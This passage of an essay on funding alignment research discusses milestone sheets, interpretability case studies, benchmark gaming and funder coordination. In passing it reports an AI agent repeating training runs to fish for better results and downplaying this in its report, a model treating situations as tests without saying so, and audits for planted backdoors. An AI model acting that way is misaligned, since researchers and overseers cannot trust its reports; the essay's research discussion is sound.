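But the team did not say how many of them it had to find. It expected to gather enough evidence to confirm that the agenda was viable, and it measured its work by the papers it submitted to conferences and journals. It also promised "a clear idea of whether developmental interpretability has legs", which allowed for a negative answer, but it did not say what result would count as one. One such result could have been that the known mechanisms formed gradually and left no trace in the theory's measurements.

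The team reported success in its 2024 follow-up, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. With its collaborators, it had learned to estimate the "local learning coefficient", roughly how much a network's weights must change before its behaviour does, in networks with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. It had detected phase transitions in toy models. Larger models did not change as sharply, but the coefficient revealed distinct stages in their development, including some in which the training loss barely moved. This last result is the strongest because the theory revealed something that the training loss, a simpler measurement, did not show.

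Nobody wrote a milestone that would settle whether the agenda passed. The team would have failed if the funders had required sharp transitions in realistic models, but passed if they had required the theory to reveal stages that the training loss does not show. Both requirements are fair readings of the 2023 proposal, and a team that chooses between them after seeing the data will naturally choose the one it has met.

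Timaeus also judged its own success. Adam Gleave, one of the donors to the follow-up, praised the team's execution but had not evaluated the research in depth and asked others not to defer to him on it. He was sceptical of this type of approach because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little, and he was counting on the team to notice a dead end and change direction. He was also an informal adviser to Timaeus. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 people work full-time on such research, so most people who know the subject well enough to judge a team probably know the team too.

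The results left almost entirely open whether the work would be useful for safety. In 2024 Timaeus was still only proposing to study how deeply safety training changes a model, whether the coefficient could expose a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), and whether the theory could support tests of more than a model's outward behaviour. Most of its experience was with networks of a few million parameters, though it later extended its measurements to models with billions. In August 2026 Hoogland reported that someone outside Timaeus had independently detected backdoors with a closely related quantity. A funder should give that result more weight than the same result from Timaeus, since the outsider had less reason to want the theory to work.

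### Sparse autoencoders met their test late

Sparse autoencoders became popular before many people had checked whether they were useful. For each word it processes, a language model internally produces a long list of numbers that mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few items in a large dictionary of "features". Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one understandable concept, such as French text or an angry tone.

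*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes sparse autoencoders as the hot topic of their field for a year and a half, during which relatively few studies rigorously compared them with standard alternatives. Most studies measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the original activity. That accuracy would have made a poor milestone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known, and found that three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

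In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether the features helped with a task people cared about, recognising when a user wants a model to help with something harmful. They reasoned that a method that would eventually support ambitious safety work should already make something new possible. A good detector must work on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team expected autoencoders to have an advantage there, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

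The simpler method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. The test prompts included harmful requests in unfamiliar "jailbreaks" (wordings that trick a model into complying) and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

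The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Adapting the autoencoders to chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder seemed to be discarding relevant information.

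The autoencoders did help the team discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe as well.

Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening but said they weren't enough on their own to justify a change of course. But other groups had found similar weaknesses, and the successes mostly came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. By December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help AI go well.

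Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not test the main claims for autoencoders. Even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better detector, because a detector that uses only a few concepts is not necessarily more reliable on unfamiliar prompts. Marks thought the result counted against interpretability in general more than against this method. A member of the DeepMind team answered that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. But Smith and colleagues had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won the comparison.

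*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends a different use of the method. It concedes that autoencoders may be weak when researchers already know which concept they want, but argues that they are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The question marks are a small example of such a concept. A funder could therefore reasonably have refused to scale up autoencoders as detectors while paying for more work on discovery, so funders have to name in each milestone the use that the larger grant will support.

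Funders could have learned this earlier. The detector experiment needed only a few thousand prompts and some classifiers that cost little to train, although someone first had to train the autoencoders, which is expensive for large models. Researchers adopted autoencoders to untangle unrelated concepts that they thought networks mix together, and that more basic assumption may also have been cheap to test. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the early evidence. In an early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense individually, but ordinary improvements to the design made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, a modest study of newer networks could have redirected the field.

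### A milestone sheet for an interpretability agenda

Suppose a team claims, as Timaeus did, that it can explain how structure forms in networks during training, and that this will help people find hidden dangers in AI models. The funder gives it a $500,000 seed grant and attaches this milestone sheet. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Milestone | Test | Pass | Fail | Judge | Grant it unlocks |
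|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model prediction | From early training data on 20 pairs of small networks, the team predicts which of each pair will form a named structure first | 15 or more correct, and at least four more than a forecast from the training loss | 12 or fewer correct, or no better than the loss forecast | A university lab that trains the networks and holds the answers | $3m |
| Planted behaviour | Outside auditors use the team's tool on 40 models, 20 of which contain a hidden behaviour | 14 or more found, at most two false alarms, and at least five more found than by equally skilled auditors with simple methods | No more found than with simple methods | The group that planted the behaviours | $12m |
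| Independent use | An AI developer or government institute uses the tool for six months on a leading model and on a copy with ten planted faults | Six or more faults found that the user's other checks missed, and the user keeps the tool at its own expense | Two or fewer found, or the user abandons the tool | The user | $50m |

A result between pass and fail earns one repeat on fresh models, without a larger grant. Someone guessing at random would get at least 15 of the 20 pairs right about 2% of the time. A team whose method is right on 80% of pairs would reach 15 about 80% of the time. The repeat raises the team's chance to 94% and barely changes the guesser's. These figures leave out the comparison with the training loss, which makes passing harder for everyone.

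Luck is therefore a much smaller problem than the possibility that a theory is right about small networks but useless for safety. Suppose the agenda starts with the 5% chance of success from the earlier example, that good agendas pass each milestone 80% of the time, and that half of the bad ones pass the small-model test because their science is sound. A pass then raises the chance of success only to about 8%, just below the break-even point for a $50 million scale-up. That justifies funding only the next test. Timaeus was in roughly this position in 2024.

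If only 10% of the remaining bad agendas can pass the planted-behaviour test, passing it raises the chance of success to 40%. A funder with plenty of money could then skip the third test and pay the full $50 million. A funder whose other grants produce $5 of value for every $1 spent needs a 42% chance to break even, and should wait for the third test. If that test has the same pass rates, passing it would raise the chance to 84%.

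Anthropic has published work that comes close to meeting the second milestone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, and another to reconstruct the activity from those sentences. AI agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made it misbehave. Anthropic also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. These results would satisfy the sheet's comparison with simpler methods but not its requirement for outside auditors, because Anthropic built the tool and ran the tests. It has published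 its code, so an outside group could repeat the tests.

The comparison should use the best simple methods available on the day of the test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined the neurons a model already has, without training any extra tool. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A team that fixed its comparison methods in 2024 would have left this one out.

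The third test uses planted faults because a leading model might have no hidden problem for the tool to find, or might have one that nobody notices. The funder would then learn very little if the tool found nothing. Planted faults give the auditors a known number to look for, but a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. For that reason, the sheet also includes a question about whether the user thinks the tool is worth paying for.

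### A milestone sheet for a theory agenda

Theorists can also offer results that could fail. Suppose a group wants to estimate how often an AI model will do something dangerous that is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. If a model misbehaves once in 10 million prompts, a test with a million random prompts has about a 10% chance of catching it. The group hopes to calculate the rate from the network's structure instead. It starts with $300,000 for 18 months, since it must pay salaries but needs little computing power.

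| Milestone | Test | Pass | Fail | Judge | Grant it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked theorem | The group proves that its approach estimates rare failures with less computation than random testing, for a stated class of networks | Proof-checking software accepts a proof of the statement agreed at the start | A counterexample, or a proof that needs an assumption known to be false of trained networks | The software for the proof, two outside theorists for the assumptions | $2m |
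| Derived algorithm | An algorithm based on the theorem estimates failure rates in 30 networks small enough for someone to check every input | Within a factor of ten for 24 or more, with 1% of the computation that random testing needs | 15 or fewer, or no better than random testing with equal computation | An outside group that holds the true rates | $8m |
| Trained models | The algorithm estimates the rates of 20 rare failures that others have planted in large language models | Within a factor of ten for 15 or more, and at least five more than extrapolation from common failures | No better than extrapolation | A government institute or an independent evaluator | $40m |

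The software can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to decide whether the theorem is the right one. The outside theorists should approve the theorem's statement before the work begins. Otherwise the group could keep adding assumptions until the theorem was easy to prove but useless, and the proof would still pass the software's check. Even a valid proof of an approved theorem doesn't show whether the theorem helps with alignment, and this would have been true of MIRI's logical induction.

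A missed deadline is weaker evidence of failure here than in the interpretability sheet, because a true theorem may take years to prove. If 18 months pass with neither a proof nor a counterexample, the funder could extend the grant once at the same annual rate, but an increase would be hard to justify.

The algorithm has to depend on the theorem. Clever programmers might solve the second task with shortcuts that don't use the theory, and the funder would then learn that the group is talented but not whether its agenda is sound. The outside group can check this by removing the part of the algorithm that comes from the theorem. If the estimates are just as good without it, the milestone is not met.

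### How teams can pass without progress

A team whose next grant depends on an interim result has a reason to make the result look good. In Cornelli and Yosha's model (*Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, 2003), a founder engages in similar "window dressing", artificially improving the company's short-term performance so that the investor is less likely to abandon it. The remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. Window dressing then makes the investor more likely to convert and own much of the company, which gives the founder a reason not to exaggerate.

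A grant has no conversion option, so exaggerating results can only help the grantee unless the funder adds a penalty. For example, the funder could require every team that reports passing a milestone to give its code and models to an outside group, which would try to reproduce the result. If the group failed, the team would be ineligible for funding for several years, while a team that reported its own failure could apply immediately with a new idea. The funder would have to keep that promise to teams that admit failure, or others would learn to hide theirs.

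A team can exaggerate its results without lying. A team that believes in its agenda might try ten versions of an experiment, report only the best, and sincerely think the other nine contained mistakes. A milestone should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the threshold, and use test cases that the team has not seen. If window dressing raised the share of bad agendas that pass from 10% to 30%, the gain from staging in the earlier example would fall by more than half.

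A team can often meet a threshold on a published safety benchmark by making its model more capable, without making it any safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of AI models both general capability tests and safety tests. They summarised each model's capability in a single score, then correlated each safety benchmark's results with that score. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, had a 79% correlation with general capability, while the capability tests had an average correlation of only 68% with one another.

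If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a team that promises to raise its score within two years could meet that milestone by waiting for a better model. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Scores on other benchmarks did not rise with capability. More capable chatbots tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well, for instance. A low correlation with capability shows that a benchmark measures something else, but what it measures may still be unimportant.

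The obvious correction is to test a fixed model with and without the team's method. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such norms, because later work tends to drop them once a benchmark becomes popular. A funder is better placed than a research community to maintain this one, since it can write the fixed model into the grant agreement. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research and want to replace it with measurement. A theory group that passed the trained-models test above would have answered this criticism with the kind of evidence they want.

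A later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks said to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

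A team could sometimes meet a benchmark milestone without any skill. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to decide whether records of AI agents at work are safe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 53% of the time, which gives it a score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models in the study. Before setting a threshold, a funder should calculate the score of a program that always gives the same answer.

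Wang and colleagues found that among seven models, those that did well on one safety benchmark tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64. The relationship disappeared with 18 models. A team that tested only seven models might report the correlation in good faith and receive a larger grant because of a coincidence.

Papers have become a weaker signal because AI agents can now produce them cheaply. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days each, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote complete papers. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had drawn conclusions from small or artificial datasets and responded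 to criticism mainly by adding caveats.

Those reviewers had spent months on the same questions, whereas a conference reviewer may have only a few hours. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Anyone who can generate papers with little effort can submit many and mention only the acceptances. Timaeus's promise in 2023 to produce papers at least committed it to months of human work, but a team can now keep the same promise with much less.

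Agents can also make their results look better than they are without being asked to. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two leading models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. One agent, Claude Fable 5, described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. The other agent left its repeats out of its report. The researchers had to check every result by hand.

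Newer models will do better research, and some of their papers will deserve acceptance. A funder will still learn little about an agenda by counting papers if any team can generate as many as it wants. But agents that can handle the engineering also make it cheaper to repeat experiments, so a funder could pay an outside group to reproduce a seed grantee's main result with an agent's help. A human expert would still have to decide whether the experiment was the right one.

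### When researchers disagree about what progress is

Some people doubt that milestones can work in alignment, because researchers have not agreed what they are trying to achieve. Even in interpretability, one of the field's more practical branches, the goals keep changing. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model to check an autoencoder against, and they doubt that one exists. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) needed dozens of authors from companies, universities and nonprofits to survey the unsolved questions.

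Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned mainly to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The team shifted because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating and increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Cammarata, however, thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks are much better than researchers had feared. These two camps would disagree about whether a milestone set in 2023 was right to reward progress towards a complete understanding of networks.

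A funder can test a team's claims without settling this argument. Timaeus said that phase transitions dominate training, and that its agenda would yield concrete new alignment techniques within two years. The DeepMind team predicted that detectors built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar prompts. Someone with no opinion about the ultimate goal of alignment research could have checked all of these claims. A team that is repeatedly wrong about its own subject is a poor candidate for a scale-up grant, however one defines progress.

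This reply is only partial. A team can choose modest claims and prove them all, and every claim in an agenda can be true without the work making any AI system safer. The funder therefore has to choose which claims to test, which means taking a position on what matters. Both sheets above assume that finding hidden or rare misbehaviour is valuable. A funder who thought the main danger lay elsewhere would need different tests.

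Teams will also work toward any test that a funder picks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's new approach, broadly supports it but warns of Goodhart's law: measures tend to become less reliable once people aim for them. A team that spends two years learning to find planted backdoors may become very good at finding only the kinds that people plant. Changing the test cases helps, as does letting a different group design each round.

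The dispute between Marks and the DeepMind team shows how a funder could make a test more informative. Before the test, the funder could ask the team and a well-informed sceptic to write down what each would conclude from a pass and from a fail. If Marks had said beforehand that even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a linear probe, the researchers could have looked for a task on which both sides expected a perfect autoencoder to win. If the team and the sceptic cannot find such a task on a seed budget, the funder can still judge the people and the argument, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI, but should not call that judgement a milestone.

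## What does a funder lose when there is no revenue?

Each of the twenty hospitals that pay for Harrow's software has decided for itself that the software is worth the money. The venture firm did not choose these hospitals, and their managers have no reason to care whether the seed investor was right. The hospitals also keep judging the software, because any of them can cancel if the new schedules are no better than the old ones. Revenue therefore gives an investor the repeated judgments of many outsiders who are spending their own money.

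Revenue is good evidence because it is frequent, expensive to fake and independent of the investors. Investors can spot a problem in monthly sales figures a year before the next round. A founder can inflate sales for a while by cutting prices or advertising heavily, but this uses up cash, which investors can see in the accounts. Independence probably matters most, because investors' first impressions are a poor guide to which of their companies will succeed, and customers who don't know those impressions can show that they were wrong.

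Seed investors often have no revenue to judge by either, but Harrow's Series A investors could count paying users. An alignment funder considering a $15 million grant has mostly the same kinds of evidence it had for the first $200,000.

| Evidence | How often it arrives | How hard it is to fake | Is it independent of earlier funders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Usually once per grant decision | Hard, if the funder picks the reviewers | Only if the funder asks new people |
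| Research results | A few times a year | Easier than it was, now that AI agents write papers | Yes, if an outsider checks them |
| Endorsements | Irregularly | Hard to forge, but cheap to give | Often not |
| Other funders' money | Once or twice a year | Hard | Often not |
| Hiring | Every few months | Hard, because recruits give up other jobs | Partly |
| Use by AI developers | Continuously | Hard if the developer pays, easier if the tool is free | Mostly |

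Use by developers is the closest substitute for revenue, but only some agendas produce a tool, and a developer who tries a free one risks at most a few days of an engineer's time. Hiring is less independent evidence than it looks, because the grant pays the salaries. If Resolution recruits well, that will be partly because Coefficient Giving promised it $160 million, so its new staff will be weaker evidence that the grant was a good decision than if they had joined before the promise.

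The team behind Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share the work of evaluating grants, thinks very few signals reliably separate good grants from bad ones, and that even fewer are hard to game. The team's software has helped distribute more than $100 million, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### When two endorsements count as one

A funder without customers to consult can ask a second funder or an outside expert. Their opinions are most useful if they are independent, which is hard to arrange in a small field with one very large donor. Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026). Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. A group that plans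 its work around one funder's taste will look good to that funder. Lewars also runs a small fund and acknowledges a conflict of interest in urging donors to spread their money.

Smaller funders do not always judge independently. Some ask Coefficient Giving where to give. On Lightcone Commons, donors can defer to a shared set of evaluators. If three donors support a research group because they follow the same evaluator, their support reflects only one judgment. Evaluators receive 2% of the money donors allocate to them, which rewards them directly for being trusted and only indirectly for being right. But the platform records their recommendations, so donors can check how good they were.

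A funder can lose a lot because of this dependence. In the worked example, 50 of 1,000 agendas were good. Suppose an adviser endorses 80% of the good agendas and 10% of the bad ones, so that an endorsed agenda has a 30% chance of success. The funder then waits for a second endorsement before paying for a scale-up.

| Source of the second endorsement | Good agendas with both | Bad agendas with both | Chance of success |
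|---|---|---|---|
| An independent judge, as accurate as the adviser | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
| A judge who follows the adviser half the time | 36 | about 52 | 41% |
| A judge who shares half of the adviser's mistakes | 32 | about 50 | 39% |
| A judge who always follows the adviser | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Half the time, the judge in the second row asks the adviser and repeats the answer, and otherwise judges independently. This removes most of the value of the second opinion. If several funders behaved this way, more than four of their endorsements would be needed to add as much evidence as one independent endorsement. A funder whose other grants produce $5 of value for every $1 spent needs at least a 42% chance to justify the scale-up. If it mistook the second endorsement for an independent one, it would estimate the chance at 77% and fund the scale-up, even though the true chance was slightly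 below 42%.

In the third row, the second judge reads everything carefully and has never spoken to the adviser, but half of the bad agendas that fooled the adviser did so through a mistake the second judge would also make. Sparse autoencoders may be a real example. When most studies judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity, a funder who consulted five interpretability researchers could easily have heard the same untested assumption from all five.

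A funder that renews its own grant faces the same problem. If the programme officer who recommended the seed grant asks the same advisers about the same team, the only new evidence is what the team did with the money. The advisers' continued enthusiasm should count for little unless they can explain which results increased it.

### Funder chicken

Other funders' decisions are also hard to interpret because donors have a reason to wait for one another. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, described the problem in 2014 with two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to pay for everything a charity needs. If either learns that the other plans to fund the charity, they have a reason to give it nothing and spend their money elsewhere. So neither has a reason to be honest about their plans, and the result is "funder chicken", in which each waits for the other to give.

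Suppose a team needs a follow-on grant of $2 million. Two funders each value the work at $16 million, and each could get $10 million of value by spending that money elsewhere. A funder who pays alone is $6 million better off than if the work had gone unfunded. If both offer, they split the cost and gain $11 million each. A funder who holds back while the other pays gains the full $16 million, because it still has its own money to spend. A funder therefore does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 55% likely to offer. If the two funders behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to offer about 55% of the time. About one time in five, both hold back and the team gets nothing, even though either funder would have gained by paying the full $2 million.

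Donors can also fail to coordinate even when neither waits for the other to give. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors who have the same favourite charity but different second choices. Each assumes the other will fund the favourite and immediately gives to their own second choice, so the favourite receives nothing.

Venture investors have the opposite incentive because waiting costs them money. If Harrow's seed investor had waited to see whether hospitals would pay for the software, the same 2 million shares would have cost $10 million instead of $4 million. Manifund observes that good seed investors will agree after one call so that nobody beats them to the deal. A donor who lets another go first pays no more later and learns from the first grant for free. The delay mostly hurts the researchers. Jesse Hoogland told Manifund that its early support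 let Timaeus start months sooner.

Some funders wait for a different reason. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) asks foundations whether they have an unspoken rule against supporting anyone who lacks a "seal of approval" from a funder they trust. Under such a rule, a group may struggle to find its first supporter and then find several at once, even though its research hasn't changed.

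Both habits make other funders' behaviour less informative. When a second funder declines to give, it may doubt the research or hope that someone else will pay. When it does give, it may have studied the work or followed the first funder. An alignment funder should therefore ask the other funder for its reasons, and when it formed its opinion, before treating its decision as evidence.

### Restoring some independence

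Blind outside review is the most direct remedy. Complete anonymity is unrealistic, since an expert on singular learning theory would quickly recognise a proposal from Timaeus. But a funder can hide who else has supported the team and what other reviewers thought, and can collect written scores before the reviewers talk. Lightcone Commons arranges debates between evaluators to improve their recommendations. This is sensible, but a donor who sees only the evaluators' opinions after a debate cannot tell how many of them reached their conclusion independently.

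The funder should include at least one reviewer from outside the usual circle, even if that person knows less. Suppose an outsider endorses only 60% of good agendas and 20% of bad ones, but errs independently of the adviser. The outsider's endorsement would raise the chance of success from 30% to 56%, whereas the better-informed judge who followed the adviser half the time raised it only to 41%. However, an outsider can be too poorly informed to help. MIRI gave a similar warning about its reviewers in 2016, so a funder should pay for enough of a reviewer's time for them to become sufficiently informed.

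When one funder limits its share of an organisation's budget, somebody else has to decide whether to fund the rest. Open Philanthropy's general reluctance to supply more than half of an organisation's budget had this effect on MIRI. Such a limit also makes funder chicken less tempting, because a second funder can't hope the first will pay for everything. But it produces another judgment only if the second funder has its own advisers. It is also hard to apply to the largest grants. If Coefficient Giving had supplied only half of Resolution's $160 million, the other $80 million would have had to come from funders that are mostly less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's size, or Resolution would have had to start much smaller.

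Lewars would solve this by creating more large funders, probably fewer than fifteen, with money from people who have grown rich from AI companies. Lewars concedes that the new funders might hire from the same pool and so share the same views. Another objection is the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can go ahead if only the most optimistic one backs it. With five independent funders who each back 10% of bad agendas, 41% of bad agendas will get at least one backer. Requiring two backers for a scale-up reduces this to 8%. If each funder backs 80% of good agendas, 99% of good agendas will still get two backers. Having several independent funders and limiting each one's share would therefore work much better than either measure alone, though every large grant would take longer to arrange.

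Funders can make research results harder to fake by paying an outside group to replicate them, provided the group earns the same whatever it finds. If 90% of good agendas and half of bad ones would pass this check, passing it raises an agenda's chance of success from 30% to 43%. The increase is modest because many bad agendas produce results that are true but irrelevant to alignment. Each funder may also wait for another to pay, since all of them can use a published replication. A natural solution would be to split the cost in proportion to each funder's budget, as Lightcone Commons does with grants.

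### Alignment companies that have customers

Some alignment research has customers. *The case for AGI safety products*, written at Apollo Research, lists several companies that sell it in some form. Irregular and Gray Swan test the security of AI systems, the AI Underwriting Company sets standards and insures against AI risks, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools.

Goodfire raised a $50 million Series A in 2025, less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures led the round, and the other investors included Lightspeed Venture Partners, B Capital and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the investment by calling interpretability one of the best bets for making AI models understandable and steerable. In February 2026 B Capital led a $150 million Series B that valued Goodfire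 at $1.25 billion. Both figures were at least six times the median for a software company's Series B.

These prices are not revenue, and neither announcement gives a sales figure. B Capital, which led the second round, already owned shares, and at least four other earlier investors took part again. They had seen more of the company by then, but they also had a stake in its reputation. Other investors in the second round were not named in the first announcement, including Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

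A funder learns more from customers' purchases. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform that companies can use to find out what a model is doing, change its behaviour and monitor it in operation. In one project, Goodfire used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Scientists can also use the platform to extract knowledge from models trained on scientific data. Goodfire identified a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease using a model built by the company Prima Mente. Its other partners include the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, which built a model of DNA.

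The Alzheimer's result is good evidence that Goodfire's methods can find real structure inside a model, but much weaker evidence about alignment, because a DNA model has no intentions to hide. Reducing hallucinations is closer to alignment because it makes a model more reliable, but a customer can check a false statement against the facts. Nobody can yet check in a similar way whether a model more capable than its users is deceiving them, so customers cannot reward a supplier for preventing such deception.

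OpenAI wants something closer to what alignment needs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company.

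Goodfire's task at OpenAI is to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That is a criticism of the arrangement as public oversight, but it makes the arrangement more useful to a funder who needs a substitute for revenue, because OpenAI's researchers can judge interpretability tools and have a practical reason to stop using any that don't help. OpenAI is still only one customer, though, and if Altman's enthusiasm for one researcher did much to bring Goodfire in, the decision is more like an expert endorsement than like twenty hospitals buying software.

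Testing and assurance raise a different problem, because the customer may prefer a reassuring answer. Apollo Research has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert human control. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning from researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, that limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar public post by Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, saying that auditors need an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

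When developers choose their own testers, a tester's growing sales could reflect tact as well as skill. An alignment funder would learn more from how often the tester found problems that the developer had missed. None of this suggests that Apollo Research has been lenient. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work publicly.

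### What revenue would add

Coefficient Giving warns founders that even if they start a company, "revenue won't necessarily track the impact you care about". It is willing to fund public benefit corporations, which are legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit, if their work serves its mission. It expects to turn down other for-profit companies but can refer the best to investors who care about safety.

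Founders who have chosen to sell their work give two main reasons. Goodfire expects to learn from applying its ideas to real models and problems. This would have helped research on sparse autoencoders, because a customer who wanted to detect harmful requests would soon have discovered that a linear probe worked better. The other reason is money. Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing demand when it became a public benefit corporation in January, and set up a separate team to build products, starting with one that monitors AI agents. Luthien, a much smaller group, made the same change because grant cycles move more slowly than the market it wants to influence, and because a start-up programme it had joined required it. Customers can also keep paying after a programme officer loses interest, which matters to groups with no other funder to turn to.

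How much weight an alignment funder should give revenue depends on what the customers are buying. Suppose 60% of good interpretability agendas and 40% of bad ones lead to a tool that companies will pay for to improve today's models. Sales would then raise an agenda's chance of success from 5% to only 7%, though the same sales might please a venture capitalist. Now suppose the customers are AI developers who keep paying because the tool finds misbehaviour that their own checks miss. If 60% of good agendas but only 10% of bad ones can achieve that, sales would raise the chance from 5% to 24%. The funder should therefore ask for sales broken down by use and look mainly at renewals by developers who use the tool to find misbehaviour.

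Revenue can also change the research. A company that can sell to hospitals and drug researchers will be tempted to move its best people to that work, and its investors may encourage the move. Apollo says it is increasing its spending on research and has adopted governance rules to protect its mission. Goodfire still pays for basic research, including the work that attracted Altman. A philanthropic funder could pay such companies specifically for alignment research that customers will not buy. The funder would then have to judge that research without revenue as a guide, as it would at a nonprofit.

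## What does a funder lose when there is no exit?

Until someone bought Harrow, the seed investor's gains were only estimates in its accounts, and any of them could have been wrong. The sale turned the stake into $60 million in cash, paid by a buyer that stood to lose money if it overpaid. The venture firm could then return money to the pension funds that had supplied it and ask them for more. A firm that has backed several companies like Harrow can raise a larger fund, but it may have to close if it has backed none.

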